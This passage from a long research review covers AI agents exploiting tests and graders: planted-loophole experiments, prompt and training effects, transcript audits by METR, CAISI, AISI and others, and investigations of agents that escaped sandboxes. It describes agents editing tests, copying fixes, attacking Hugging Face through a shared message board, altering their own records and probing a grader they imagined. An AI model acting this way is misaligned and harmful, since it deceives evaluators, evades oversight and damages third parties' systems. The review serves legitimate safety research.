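| Scoring from a clean copy of the code | Fails | Succeeds | 0% |
| No access to test data during training | Succeeds | Fails | 50% |
| Both protections | Fails | Fails | 0% |

Each protection stopped only the attack it was designed for. The ordinary agents never tried to use the test data, but this is weak evidence about current systems because both language models were small and dated. The 50% figure is also hard to interpret because it combines two agent designs. It would be the same if one design always tampered and the other never did. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the protections than about how often agents tamper.

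Thaman reports a case in which removing access to a grader's file did not stop the agent from doing its task. The task was to search a 50-megabyte log for records that met certain conditions, which takes about eight tool calls. An agent running o3 instead found the matching record numbers in the grader's file and copied them in two calls. Once Thaman removed the folder containing the file, the same agent did the search. Across the benchmark, such changes cut the rate of exploitation by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 87.7%, without reducing task success. Hiding the tests in ImpossibleBench had a drawback because agents also used them for honest work, whereas the log search didn't require the grader's file.

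### When an honest solution exists

The log search comes from a benchmark in which agents could solve every task honestly. Thaman gave each of 13 models 40 separate tasks and 35 chains of linked tasks. Exploitation rates ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, far below GPT-5's rates on the impossible SWE-bench tasks. The difference suggests that models exploit tests much more often when they have no honest way to solve the task, although the two experiments also used different models, tasks and prompts. With so few runs per model, a model with no observed exploits could still have a true rate of a few percent.

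BaitBench also made the shortcut optional in two of its three tasks, but the rates of exploitation were much higher. Prasad and colleagues asked seven agents to build models that predict a value from a table of numbers. In one task, each row belonged to an entity, such as a user, and the same entities appeared in the training data and the public test. An agent could learn the general pattern or look up each entity's earlier values. Looking up values raised the public score but didn't help with new entities, so a hidden test with new entities showed which method the agent had used. In the third task, the labels were coin flips, so an honest agent could only report that there was nothing to learn.

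Two language models classified 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking. The rate was 82.5% for the task with repeated entities, but 16.3% for the coin flips. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest overall rate, at 76.1%. These rates depend partly on what counts as an exploit. Half the runs had instructions to maximise the public score, with no warning about shortcuts. Looking up a known user's history can also be good practice if the model will serve the same users later. It is a poor choice for new users, but it does not necessarily break a rule.

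Experiments have linked task difficulty to both more and less exploitation. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) reports on eight models that attempted twenty tasks three times each, and more of the models tended to attempt exploits on harder tasks. Thaman's models with exploit rates near zero also exploited more on harder variants. But in ImpossibleBench, agents passed the impossible version more often when the original task was easy. A likely explanation is that difficulty makes solving a task honestly less attractive, which matters only if the task is solvable. On an impossible task, an agent may have to understand the code before it can produce even a false pass.

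### The wording of the instructions

Zhong and colleagues tried four prompts on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks. The loosest was an instruction to follow the specification and pass all tests, which was impossible. The strictest was an instruction to stop and explain any flawed test. GPT-5's pass rate fell from 92% with loose wording to 1% with the strictest, and o3's fell from over 85% to 33%. Wording mattered less on SWE-bench, where GPT-5 passed 66% of conflicting tasks under a looser prompt and 54% under the strict one. Letting agents end the run by asking for human help had a larger effect, reducing GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but it affected Claude Opus 4.1 much less.

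Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, repeated the idea with newer models and 20 small Python tasks, each with four correct tests and one that contradicted the specification. They told agents to follow the specification and not to modify the test file, and said that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. In the 600 preregistered runs, GPT-5.6 Sol exploited the faulty test in 86% of its attempts, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never did so in 240 runs, and reported the faulty test in 238 of them. Two models added later, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Kimi K3, exploited it at rates of 100% and 69%.

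Ozer and Nti then added a short instruction to follow the specification if a test contradicted it, leave the test failing and explain the conflict. They told the agent that this was an acceptable outcome. With the instruction, none of the seven models exploited the test in 280 runs. In the matching runs without it, the five models that exploited tests had done so 88% of the time. Their earlier behaviour therefore shows how they resolved conflicting demands, but it doesn't show that they would disobey a clear order of priority.

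Among the three preregistered models that exploited tests, only 27% of the exploiting runs ended with a report that clearly explained the conflict. Ambiguous instructions do not explain why so many agents kept quiet, because agents recognised the conflict in their reasoning in 97% of all exploiting runs, including those of the two added models. Kimi K3 usually violated the specification openly, clearly explaining the conflict in 70 of 83 cases, whereas Gemini 3.6 Flash never gave a clear explanation.

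A sentence about how the grader works can change whether an agent exploits a test. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments in which agents were given impossible programming tasks and instructed not to exploit the faulty test. Of 68 agents working alone, 30 exploited it after reading that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 did so, although these agents worked in teams with an empty shared record.

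The shared record had an even larger effect. When it contained a teammate's exploit marked as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it broke the rule, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Most agents copied an exploit even when the record marked it as rejected. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception and reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it saw an accepted exploit. Leftovers from earlier runs can therefore also change how willing the next agent is to exploit a test.

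General warnings have worked less well than Ozer and Nti's instruction. Prasad and colleagues added a rule against several kinds of shortcut, including the one with repeated entities, and the average rate fell only from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the drop, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate rose. Ozer and Nti told agents exactly what to do when the conflict arose and that a failing test was acceptable. BaitBench agents still had a score to maximise and had to recognise which methods the rule covered. The experiments also used different models, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the wording contributed.

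OpenAI has tested how the scaffold and prompt together affect a more serious behaviour, compromising infrastructure outside the task. In July 2026, agents in ExploitGym, one of its cybersecurity evaluations, which included tasks that may have been impossible, broke out of their test environment and into systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI then built an evaluation to measure how often models compromise outside infrastructure. It found that the rate can be more than 100 times lower with the scaffold and system prompt that customers use than with the lightweight prompts it uses to evaluate research models. The customer system prompt encourages the model to stay within bounds.

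OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary and does not report the number of runs or the starting rate with the result. It also changed the scaffold and the prompt together, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. Still, an evaluator who removes the production setup to measure a model's full ability may be testing a system that behaves very differently from the one customers use.

### Training

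*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of open models to test whether reinforcement learning makes models more likely to exploit a task. Each pair consisted of an original model and a version that developers had further trained, using reinforcement learning, to reason. The eight test settings included a sales agent that could reach its quota only by recording invalid sales, and a data-entry agent that could invent an answer for a task whose description was missing. In every pair, the trained version exploited the settings more often than the original, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in coding settings and 43% in the others.

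Thaman found a wider gap between two DeepSeek models built on the same base. DeepSeek-V3, which learned mainly from examples, exploited 0.6% of tasks, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned by reinforcement, exploited 13.9%. But all of their training after the base model differed, not just the reinforcement learning. Greater skill may also explain part of such increases in exploitation, since Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that the earlier models in their pairs sometimes made too little progress in the complicated settings to exploit anything.

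Developers can also train models to exploit tests less. In ImpossibleBench, Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 exploited tests less often than the older Sonnet 3.7. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. These flags cover more than test exploitation, and OpenAI cautions that the models' awareness of being evaluated limits what its alignment results show.

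### One model with two very different rates

Claude Sonnet 5.5 exploited the test in none of its 120 runs in Ozer and Nti's experiment, but it did exploit impossible tests in another. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) ran it on ImpossibleBench's LiveCodeBench tasks, where it passed 39 of 90 one-off tasks, each time by adding a special case. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 5 of 90 and Haiku 5.5 passed 2 of 60. No model passed a conflicting task.

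Both experiments used faulty tests, but Ozer and Nti set simple tasks, such as recognising a palindrome, and the agent submitted a report in which it could point out the fault. Ghosh used harder puzzles, gave agents three submissions with feedback, and ended the run as soon as one passed. His agents wrote a report only when he asked for one. Any of these differences might matter, but neither experiment shows which did.

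Exploitation rates from these experiments therefore can't be used to estimate the rate in ordinary evaluations. The researchers made sure that every task contained a loophole, and often that it had no honest solution. In an ordinary benchmark, the rate also depends on how many tasks have a loophole and how often agents find it. If 4% of tasks had a loophole and an agent exploited half of those, its exploitation rate would be 2% on the benchmark and 50% in an experiment made up only of such tasks. An experiment can also underestimate the rate, because a real test environment may contain loopholes that no experimenter thought to plant.

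Comparisons within an experiment are more reliable, since the planted loophole is the same in every condition. But they may not hold outside the experiment if agents treat an obviously contradictory test as artificial. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that models very rarely wrote that they might be in a test. This is only a lower bound on how often models suspected it, since written reasoning is incomplete and some developers release only summaries of it.

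## Audits of evaluation logs: how often models take unintended routes

To learn how often agents exploit loopholes that nobody planted, evaluators check how agents reached their answers in transcripts collected for another purpose, usually to measure programming or hacking skill. Published rates range from under 1% to over 70%. Much of this range comes from differences in what evaluators counted and what the agents could access.

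### How auditors search transcripts

Few evaluators can read all their transcripts, and Hamin and Edelman warn that spot checks may miss infrequent behaviour. Most auditors therefore have a language model read the transcripts first. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system in which three models read each transcript together with the intended solution, a list of known kinds of cheating on that benchmark, and examples of what does and doesn't count as cheating. Each model identifies any messages that contain cheating and rates its confidence from 1 to 10. CAISI reports cases with an average confidence of at least 5, and people checked every successful case before publication.

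Reviewing models miss cases partly because the evidence is sparse. *Aligning Autoresearch* describes 169 transcripts of research agents, most containing exploits that the researchers had inserted. The median transcript had over a million characters and 264 commands, only one of which was part of an exploit. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) at the security company Dreadnode found that their reviewing model overlooked clues in transcripts of more than 100 messages. They added a keyword search and asked a person to settle the remaining disagreements.

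*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis et al., 2026) measured reviewing models' errors by comparing two models with human judges. In the search for runs where the agent had improper access to the answer, GPT-5.4 caught 70% of the cases and correctly cleared 84% of the other runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 42% and cleared 95%.

These error rates matter most when the behaviour is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 runs contain improper access. A reviewer as accurate as GPT-5.4 would find 7 of them and wrongly flag about 158 of the other 990. People who check the flagged runs can remove the false alarms, but they won't find the three missed cases. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues therefore advise auditors to read a sample of unflagged runs too (*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, 2026).

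Some false alarms come from a lack of context. On CVE-Bench, where agents must attack software with known flaws, Mohl and colleagues' reviewing models flagged almost every run, probably because the tasks involve looking for information that is out of bounds. People also disagree about how to classify runs. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026), two of the researchers independently sorted 39 runs into three categories and disagreed on eight, with the same person always taking the stricter view.

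### Early audits by METR and CAISI

In an early public audit, *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the independent evaluation group METR reported that o3 tried to exploit the scoring or the set-up in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a general set of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, the rate was more than 43 times higher. METR suggests this may be because o3 could see the entire scoring function on RE-Bench, but the tasks were also harder and the scaffolds differed.

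METR searched for these runs in two ways. On RE-Bench, people inspected suspiciously high scores. On HCAST, another model read the transcripts because scores there cannot exceed 1. To compare the methods, METR tried both on RE-Bench runs by an older Claude model. Both methods found the same two cases, but two more turned up only in the transcript review and one only in the score check. METR concluded that its counts could be significant underestimates.

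In late 2025, CAISI reviewed its existing evaluation logs and sorted the unintended routes it found into solution contamination, where the model finds the answer, and grader gaming, where the model satisfies only the scoring code. The table lists the cases in which the model was scored as passing.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Solution contamination | Grader gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 40 | GPT-5 found solutions online three times, o3 once | None reported |
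| SWE-bench Verified | 498 | o3 read newer versions of the code twice | o4-mini wrote code that passed the tests without a real repair five times |
| CVE-Bench, internal version | 15 | None reported | Opus 4, o3, o4-mini, o1 and GPT-4o caused the required effect without using the intended flaw |

In one of its five cases, o4-mini had to repair a bug that made an internal check fail, but it disabled the check instead. Several models found the same loopholes on CVE-Bench, which suggests that the fault lay in particular tasks rather than in one model's behavior. The table omits the Cybench flag that someone had accidentally left in a configuration file, where agents found it.

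CAISI found that successful exploits were rare on most of its benchmarks but attempts were much more common. Every model it checked guessed flags on Cybench without success, and o4-mini edited SWE-bench Verified's test files eight times without effect. Some models weakened the protections in their own copy of a target program, which did not affect the server they were supposed to attack. A low rate of successful exploits can therefore reflect good test design as much as the agent's honesty.

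### Answers on the open web

CAISI's Cybench cases depended on internet access, which is also the subject of an audit by Scale AI, a company that builds and runs AI evaluations. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) tested three Perplexity search agents on questions from three public benchmarks. The agents were supposed to research the answers, but for about 3% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 expert questions, they retrieved a copy of the benchmark from the website Hugging Face. In one case, an agent discarded its own answer and used the one in the copy.

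Han and colleagues then blocked Hugging Face and repeated those questions, and accuracy fell by about 15%. This figure applies only to the questions for which the agents had found a copy, although CAISI's *Background* to its audit gives it as a drop in the models' performance. If it means 15 percentage points, accuracy on the whole exam would fall by about half a point. That could still change a ranking, because leading models may be only a few points apart.

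Blocking one site did not remove every source of answers. Scores also fell when the researchers restricted searches to pages from before a benchmark's release, which suggests that later pages had been raising them. The problem varied by agent, and those from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, perhaps because their search tools could not read the site's dataset previews. A later study, *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026), found that answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in one older medical benchmark could be retrieved from the web.

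Kouremetis and colleagues found much higher rates on Cybench. They tested 22 models with web search tools on 23 of the benchmark's tasks, at first with no rule against looking up solutions. Of the 210 passes, they classed 78 (37.1%) as involving cheating, nearly always a web search. They counted a search as cheating if its wording showed that the agent was looking for that particular puzzle, even if it found nothing useful. A pass could therefore be classed as cheating even if the agent solved the puzzle by itself after searching.

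The results under a strict prompt support this reading. When the prompt listed the forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure, cheated passes fell from 78 to 11. Total passes fell only from 210 to 185, because clean passes rose from 132 to 174. Each model tried each task only once per prompt, so chance explains some of the change, but agents evidently took the shortcut in some cases where they did not need it.

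Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an audit at Cursor in which a model reviewed 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a programming benchmark similar to SWE-bench Verified. The reviewer was not told whether each run had passed, so that the result would not influence its verdict. It judged that in 63% of the successful runs, the agent had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. The agent found the fix on the web in 57% of all runs and in the repository's history in 9%.

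When Cursor closed both routes, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. It would have fallen to about 32% if the model had been unable to fix any of the bugs whose fixes it had copied. The audit's count of copied fixes therefore doesn't measure how often the model needed to copy. Cursor sells coding agents and has an interest in how rival models look, but the score of its own model, Composer 2.5, fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%.

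### The UK audit

AISI's July 2026 audit of its cybersecurity tasks counts any out-of-scope or forbidden action that an agent uses as a shortcut to the goal. The institute did not prompt any model to cheat. It used a language model as a monitor to label whole runs and individual actions, and tested the monitor on cases that people had already found.

According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026), AISI ran each of five models 475 times. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the share of runs in which each model made an attempt:

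| Model | Runs with an attempt |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

Each model had only 475 runs, so chance could easily explain the difference between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Chance is less likely to explain the difference between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview, although repeated runs on the same tasks give less information than the same number of runs on separate tasks. AISI treats all the rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed cases.

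Agents searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems other than the target, or probed the evaluation software for the answer. Some tried several methods in one run. The OpenAI models mostly attacked other systems and searched the internet, whereas the Claude models more often tried to get around the sandbox's restrictions. During a task that a configuration error had made impossible, one attempt set off a security alert at AISI.

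These attempts did not necessarily raise any scores. AISI's staff read transcripts by hand for all the capability results they publish, and they know of no successful cheating left in those results. This checking takes time and cannot always make a result reliable, as METR found with its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol.

AISI found no clear trend between a model's capability and its rate of attempts, and concluded that the details of training matter a great deal. It tested only five models from two developers, too few to reveal a general trend, but Kouremetis and colleagues found no systematic relationship among their 22 models either.

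### Asking the agent, or reading its reasoning

AISI asked models whether they had broken the rules, which takes much less work than auditing logs. The models did not consistently acknowledge their attempts, and they described them as wrong less than half the time. Some admitted the action but said it was permitted, and they may have misunderstood the task's limits.

METR got a clearer answer from o3 in 2025. After o3 planned to take a result that the scoring system had already computed, METR asked whether the plan followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. But on some other tasks, o3 reliably judged that its exploits were in line with what users wanted. The answers therefore depend on the task as well as the model, and an auditor who relied on them would miss cases where the model considered its action acceptable.

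The chain of thought also looked more useful in METR's work than it did a year later. In a pilot with OpenAI, METR built a classifier to search o3's reasoning on 2,752 past queries for signs of reward hacking. OpenAI returned the 15 highest-scoring examples, and METR's staff confirmed that the classifier had correctly identified reasoning about reward hacking. Because they checked only these examples, they could not tell how many others the classifier had missed.

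AISI first identified the unauthorised actions, then looked for the reasoning behind them. Claude Opus 4.7 had written no reasoning in 87% of its cases, because it controls how much it writes before each action. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the unauthorised action in 40% of its cases. Explicit reasoning about the rules did not always stop a model from breaking them. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol considered whether using a certain interface would break the rules, then chose a different prohibited action.

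### Rates across successive models

Luo and colleagues at Scale AI published a larger audit in September 2026. They examined 3,810 passing runs from five groups of benchmarks and separated two kinds of bad pass. An *unearned* pass is any pass that does not reflect the intended ability. For example, an agent wrote seven working tests but put them in a different file than the task required, and the grader accepted them. A *violation* also requires evidence that the agent knowingly used an exploit or misrepresented its work, in a way that affected the grade or was meant to.

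Among SWE-bench Pro tasks that the compared models had passed, the share with a violation rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5, and from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It then fell to 11% for Claude Fable 5.1 and to zero, on 96 tasks, for GPT-6 Astra.

Some of Fable 5.1's improvement comes from the way Luo and colleagues calculated the rate. If a model stops copying the answer and fails the task instead, the task drops out of the comparison. Fable 5.1 passed 36 of the 49 tasks that Fable 5 passed. On those 36, Fable 5's rate was still 67%, so the loss of the other 13 explains only a small part of the fall.

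A change in access is harder to rule out as the cause of the decline. Most of the decline came from agents no longer copying fixes from the version history, and Luo and colleagues did not ensure that every model had the same access to that history or to the network. They therefore don't attribute the decline to better alignment. Poolside's audit of its own models suggests that access could have made a large difference. Its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that after the company removed leaked history from the benchmarks it used, a reviewing model and people found no significant reward hacking in its runs. However, the reviewing model looked only for specific strategies, such as copying from that history or searching the web for solutions.

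### Why the rates cannot be set side by side

Because CAISI looks at the evaluator's purpose and AISI at the task's scope and rules, they would classify some runs differently. If an agent passes by copying a published fix that nobody told it not to look up, CAISI counts the run as an unintended solution, but AISI may not count it as cheating. If an agent attacks the evaluator's server, fails, and then solves the task as intended, AISI counts this as cheating. CAISI could record the attempt but would not count the pass as an unintended solution.

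Auditors also divide by different totals, as the table shows.

| Audit | What the auditors counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Passes that relied on newer code | o3's runs on SWE-bench Verified | 0.4% |
| METR | Reward hacking, including failed attempts | o3's runs on HCAST | 0.7% |
| AISI | Attempts outside the scope or against the rules | GPT-5.4's runs on cybersecurity tasks | 14.1% |
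| Kouremetis and colleagues | Passes with any sign of cheating | Passes by 22 models on Cybench, with no rule against it | 37.1% |
| Jain | Passes that retrieved the known repair | Opus 4.8's passes on SWE-bench Pro | 63% |
| Luo and colleagues | Tasks with a violation in any passing run | 49 SWE-bench Pro tasks that Fable 5 passed | 73% |

A rate can be much higher when measured as a share of passes than as a share of all runs. If an agent passes 20 of 100 runs and copies the answer in 10 of those passes, it copied in 50% of passes but 10% of runs. Luo and colleagues' method can raise the figure further, because it flags a whole task for one violation, even if the agent's other attempts at that task had none.

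How often a single model attempts to cheat depends heavily on the test. GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat in 14.1% of its runs for AISI. In Kouremetis and colleagues' tests, it attempted to cheat on 13 of 23 tasks when they gave no rule, on 7 when they told it not to search for solutions, and on 2 when they threatened automatic failure.

Instructions have not always helped this much. METR tried several additions to the prompt on a task that o3 often exploited. According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), o3 exploited the task in 80% of runs with the original prompt and in 95% when METR asked it to use only methods the designer had probably intended. With 20 runs per prompt, the difference is three runs and may be due to chance, but the request clearly did not solve the problem.

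## Incident investigations: when agents went beyond the test environment

The audits mostly found small acts, such as a web search for a solution or an edited test file. But in a few evaluations, agents entered computers unrelated to their tasks, including some that belonged to other companies. The organisations that ran these tests then reconstructed what had happened, sometimes with outside help. Their reports trace how an agent got from its task to someone else's systems, but give little evidence of how often this happens.

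### A broken challenge in 2024

OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), the safety report on its first reasoning model, describes an early case. OpenAI tested the model on capture-the-flag tasks, in which each practice target runs in its own container. In one task, a fault in the test software kept the target from starting. The model searched the network for the target and found that a misconfiguration let it control the software that managed the containers. It tried to work out why the target had failed, and when that didn't help, it started a new copy of the target in a way that revealed the flag.

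OpenAI considered this harmless and similar to ordinary troubleshooting by a system administrator. But it also noted that the model had responded to an impossible goal by gaining access to more resources and using them in an unexpected way. The model used only OpenAI's own test host. Still, a grader that only compares flags would have recorded a pass on a task that nobody could solve as intended.

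### The attack on Hugging Face

In 2026, impossible tasks and an overlooked connection led AI agents to attack another company during a test on the ExploitGym benchmark. ExploitGym measures whether a model can turn a specified flaw in a program into a working attack that retrieves a flag. OpenAI runs such tests before releasing a model to decide what safeguards the model needs. It turns off the filters that normally block dangerous requests because they would hide what the model can do. The agents worked in sandboxes that were supposed to have no internet access, but they could install software from a shared internal package service.

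OpenAI's technical report traces the problem to training. On May 8, an agent was given a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because it required online documents the agent couldn't reach. The agent kept looking for a solution and tried to reach the internet through the package service. It failed, but it left a file on the service. Four days later, another agent that lacked a file it needed left a note there asking other agents for it. More agents found such notes and added their own, using the service as a message board.

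| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Reached the internet through the package service | An internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden access around this time |
| June 26–27 | Gained administrator rights over the service during ExploitGym runs | Staff investigated an alert and decided not to stop the run |
| July 4–7 | Overloaded the service until it failed | Took it offline, rebuilt it and resumed the tests |
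| July 8–9 | Set up a new message board and reached the internet again | Did not notice |
| July 10–13 | Found exposed login credentials and broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| July 19–21 | Attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure | Investigated an alert, stopped ExploitGym and disclosed the incident |

At Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, the agents began by extracting confidential data from a server on July 11. By July 13, they had run their own commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets for the site, gained administrator access to a group of machines, and downloaded four private code repositories.

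METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between July 8 and 13. They posted over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

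OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so most never took part in the attack. But of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined. Vaid had found a similar effect on a small scale in experiments where agents copied exploits from a shared record.

Hugging Face discovered the break-in before OpenAI did and disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On July 19, eight days after the break-in began, an alert about activity inside OpenAI's infrastructure led OpenAI to its own agents. Some of these agents ran a different internal model and had regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI found evidence of a link to Hugging Face on July 20.

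OpenAI had received earlier warnings. In June, the staff who investigated the first alert connected it to ExploitGym and the message board. But after the outage in July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the board or understand why it mattered. OpenAI has since begun monitoring model reasoning, which it believes would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

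### Impossible tasks, long runs and rewarded probing

OpenAI then looked for conditions that went with probing. No model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%. Yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from this group. On these figures, a task that no model had solved was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved:

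(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

Impossibility probably explains much of this difference, but agents that solved their tasks also stopped working and had no reason to ask for help, so agents with unsolved tasks had more time to find the board. It's unclear how many of the 198 tasks were impossible. According to METR, the benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets can't be attacked through the intended flaw. That is more than the 22% that no model solved, possibly because models obtained some of those targets' flags in another way.

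OpenAI gave its agents different limits on how much they could reason, some far above those in its products. The longer it let an agent work, the more likely the agent was to probe its sandbox and eventually use the message board. A long run offers more opportunities for this, but the agent's behavior may also change during the run. In a separate post in July, OpenAI reported that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs.

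Probing also increased during training. In one training task, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, but the site gave it no way to set one. After exploring widely, the agent found that its browser had full control of the machine, and used this to change the time. In another task, an agent was supposed to recreate a hidden program by testing how the program responded to inputs, but it found a way to reach the original and copied it. Both agents received a reward for this.

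OpenAI searched the reasoning from one of the training runs behind its research model and found that this kind of probing became more common over part of the run. That fits Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning made open models exploit tasks more often. But OpenAI had no matching run without the faulty rewards, so it can't tell how much of the increase those rewards caused. Agents based on the research model had trained during the weeks when the earlier message board and internet access were available, which may be why they set up a new board less than a day after the July runs began.

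### What the agents believed about the grader

Agents on the message board soon learned how to work out the correct flag for any task without attacking the target. The agent that started the main board had spent hours on its target before concluding that the specified flaw could never reveal the flag. It then asked for ideas on the board. Within an hour, another agent suggested how the benchmark generated its flags, and a third later confirmed the method by comparing a flag it produced with a real one.

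As METR understands OpenAI's set-up, submitting that flag would have been enough to pass. But the agents had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and had been told in their instructions that they would fail if they used anything except the specified flaw. They concluded from this that a model would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained its flag in the wrong way. They called such a grader "causal" and described agents that had already seen their flags as "poisoned".

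In the notation used earlier for an agent test, the real grader was G(eₙ). The agents believed in a grader Ĝ that considered everything they had seen and done as well as the final state:

Ĝ(o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, eₙ)

An agent on an impossible task could have satisfied the real grader by submitting the flag, but the agents imagined a grader that also required the whole run to look legitimate. OpenAI could not have predicted their behaviour by studying its own scoring code, because they were responding to a check that didn't exist. This problem doesn't arise when testing a sorting function, because the function has no expectations about how it will be judged.

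This belief shaped most of the work on the board in the two days before the attack. Agents built easier versions of their target programs and tried to get the test to load them. Others looked for ways to interfere with the grading or alter the record of their actions. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contain altered records, and the alterations all appear to be small trials. One agent took over the notes of the agent that started the board and sent out hundreds of assignments.

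The agents also ran experiments to learn about the grader. An agent normally stops when it submits its answer, so it never sees the scoring. Some agents left scripts that would report to the board once scoring began. These scripts could break the grading and could not benefit the agents that left them, so the organisers recruited agents that had little budget left or were already "poisoned". One script sent back the beginning of the command that started the scoring. Agents continued to look for ways around the transcript check.

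METR concludes that the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this research. The agents hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs that would show how the grader worked. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in the grader and 89 in finding solutions or other agents' transcripts. According to METR's analysis, the main motive was learning about the grader for about 60% of them and finding solutions or transcripts for about 30%.

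OpenAI's report gives a simpler explanation, that the agents were looking for solutions online. The two explanations overlap, because a transcript of a successful run could contain a solution and also show what the grader accepted. METR says it often couldn't separate these motives and didn't have time to check the classifications carefully. It has stronger evidence that agents held a false belief about the grader, because the agents discussed it openly in their messages and reasoning.

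Vaid's experiments also support the idea that beliefs about a grader affect behaviour, because adding a sentence about what would count as a pass made agents much more willing to exploit a faulty test. But we can't know what the ExploitGym agents would have done if they had understood the grader correctly. Many might have submitted the flags they had worked out and left Hugging Face alone. OpenAI would then have recorded undeserved passes, perhaps without noticing anything unusual.

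METR found that the agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. One concluded, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back, including one that refused to take part and another that blocked a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). METR searched all the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that tried.

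### How METR investigated the incident

Three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. OpenAI set the dates the investigation would cover, which excluded the earlier incidents in training and the later attack on its own systems. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six closely matched questions METR had already published, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, about whether ExploitGym itself had contributed to the behaviour. The researchers could request data, but they had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and couldn't run the research model, which OpenAI had locked away. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but METR states that nothing important to its conclusions was lost except where the report notes it.

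The researchers received about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long. They could read only a small part themselves, so they had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol search and summarise the rest. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The reviewing agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. One failed to make clear that an agent had been deceptive when it gave a malicious code change a harmless description.

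GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the model gave misleading answers about the attack. The figures for the size of the message board are fairly reliable because they come from a copy of the board. The researchers also traced a random sample of 100 messages and concluded that the transcripts they had covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. The figures for the agents' motives are much less certain because they depend on one model's interpretation of another model's reasoning.

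### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude broke into the systems of real organisations in six of the 141,006 runs in which it might have had internet access. Anthropic found a seventh such run in August, in transcripts that the first search had missed.

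In all seven runs, the agents worked alone on capture-the-flag tasks built by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for developers. The prompts described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, so the agents didn't have to break out of the environment to reach the internet.

| Model | Runs | What the agent did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
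|---|---|---|---|
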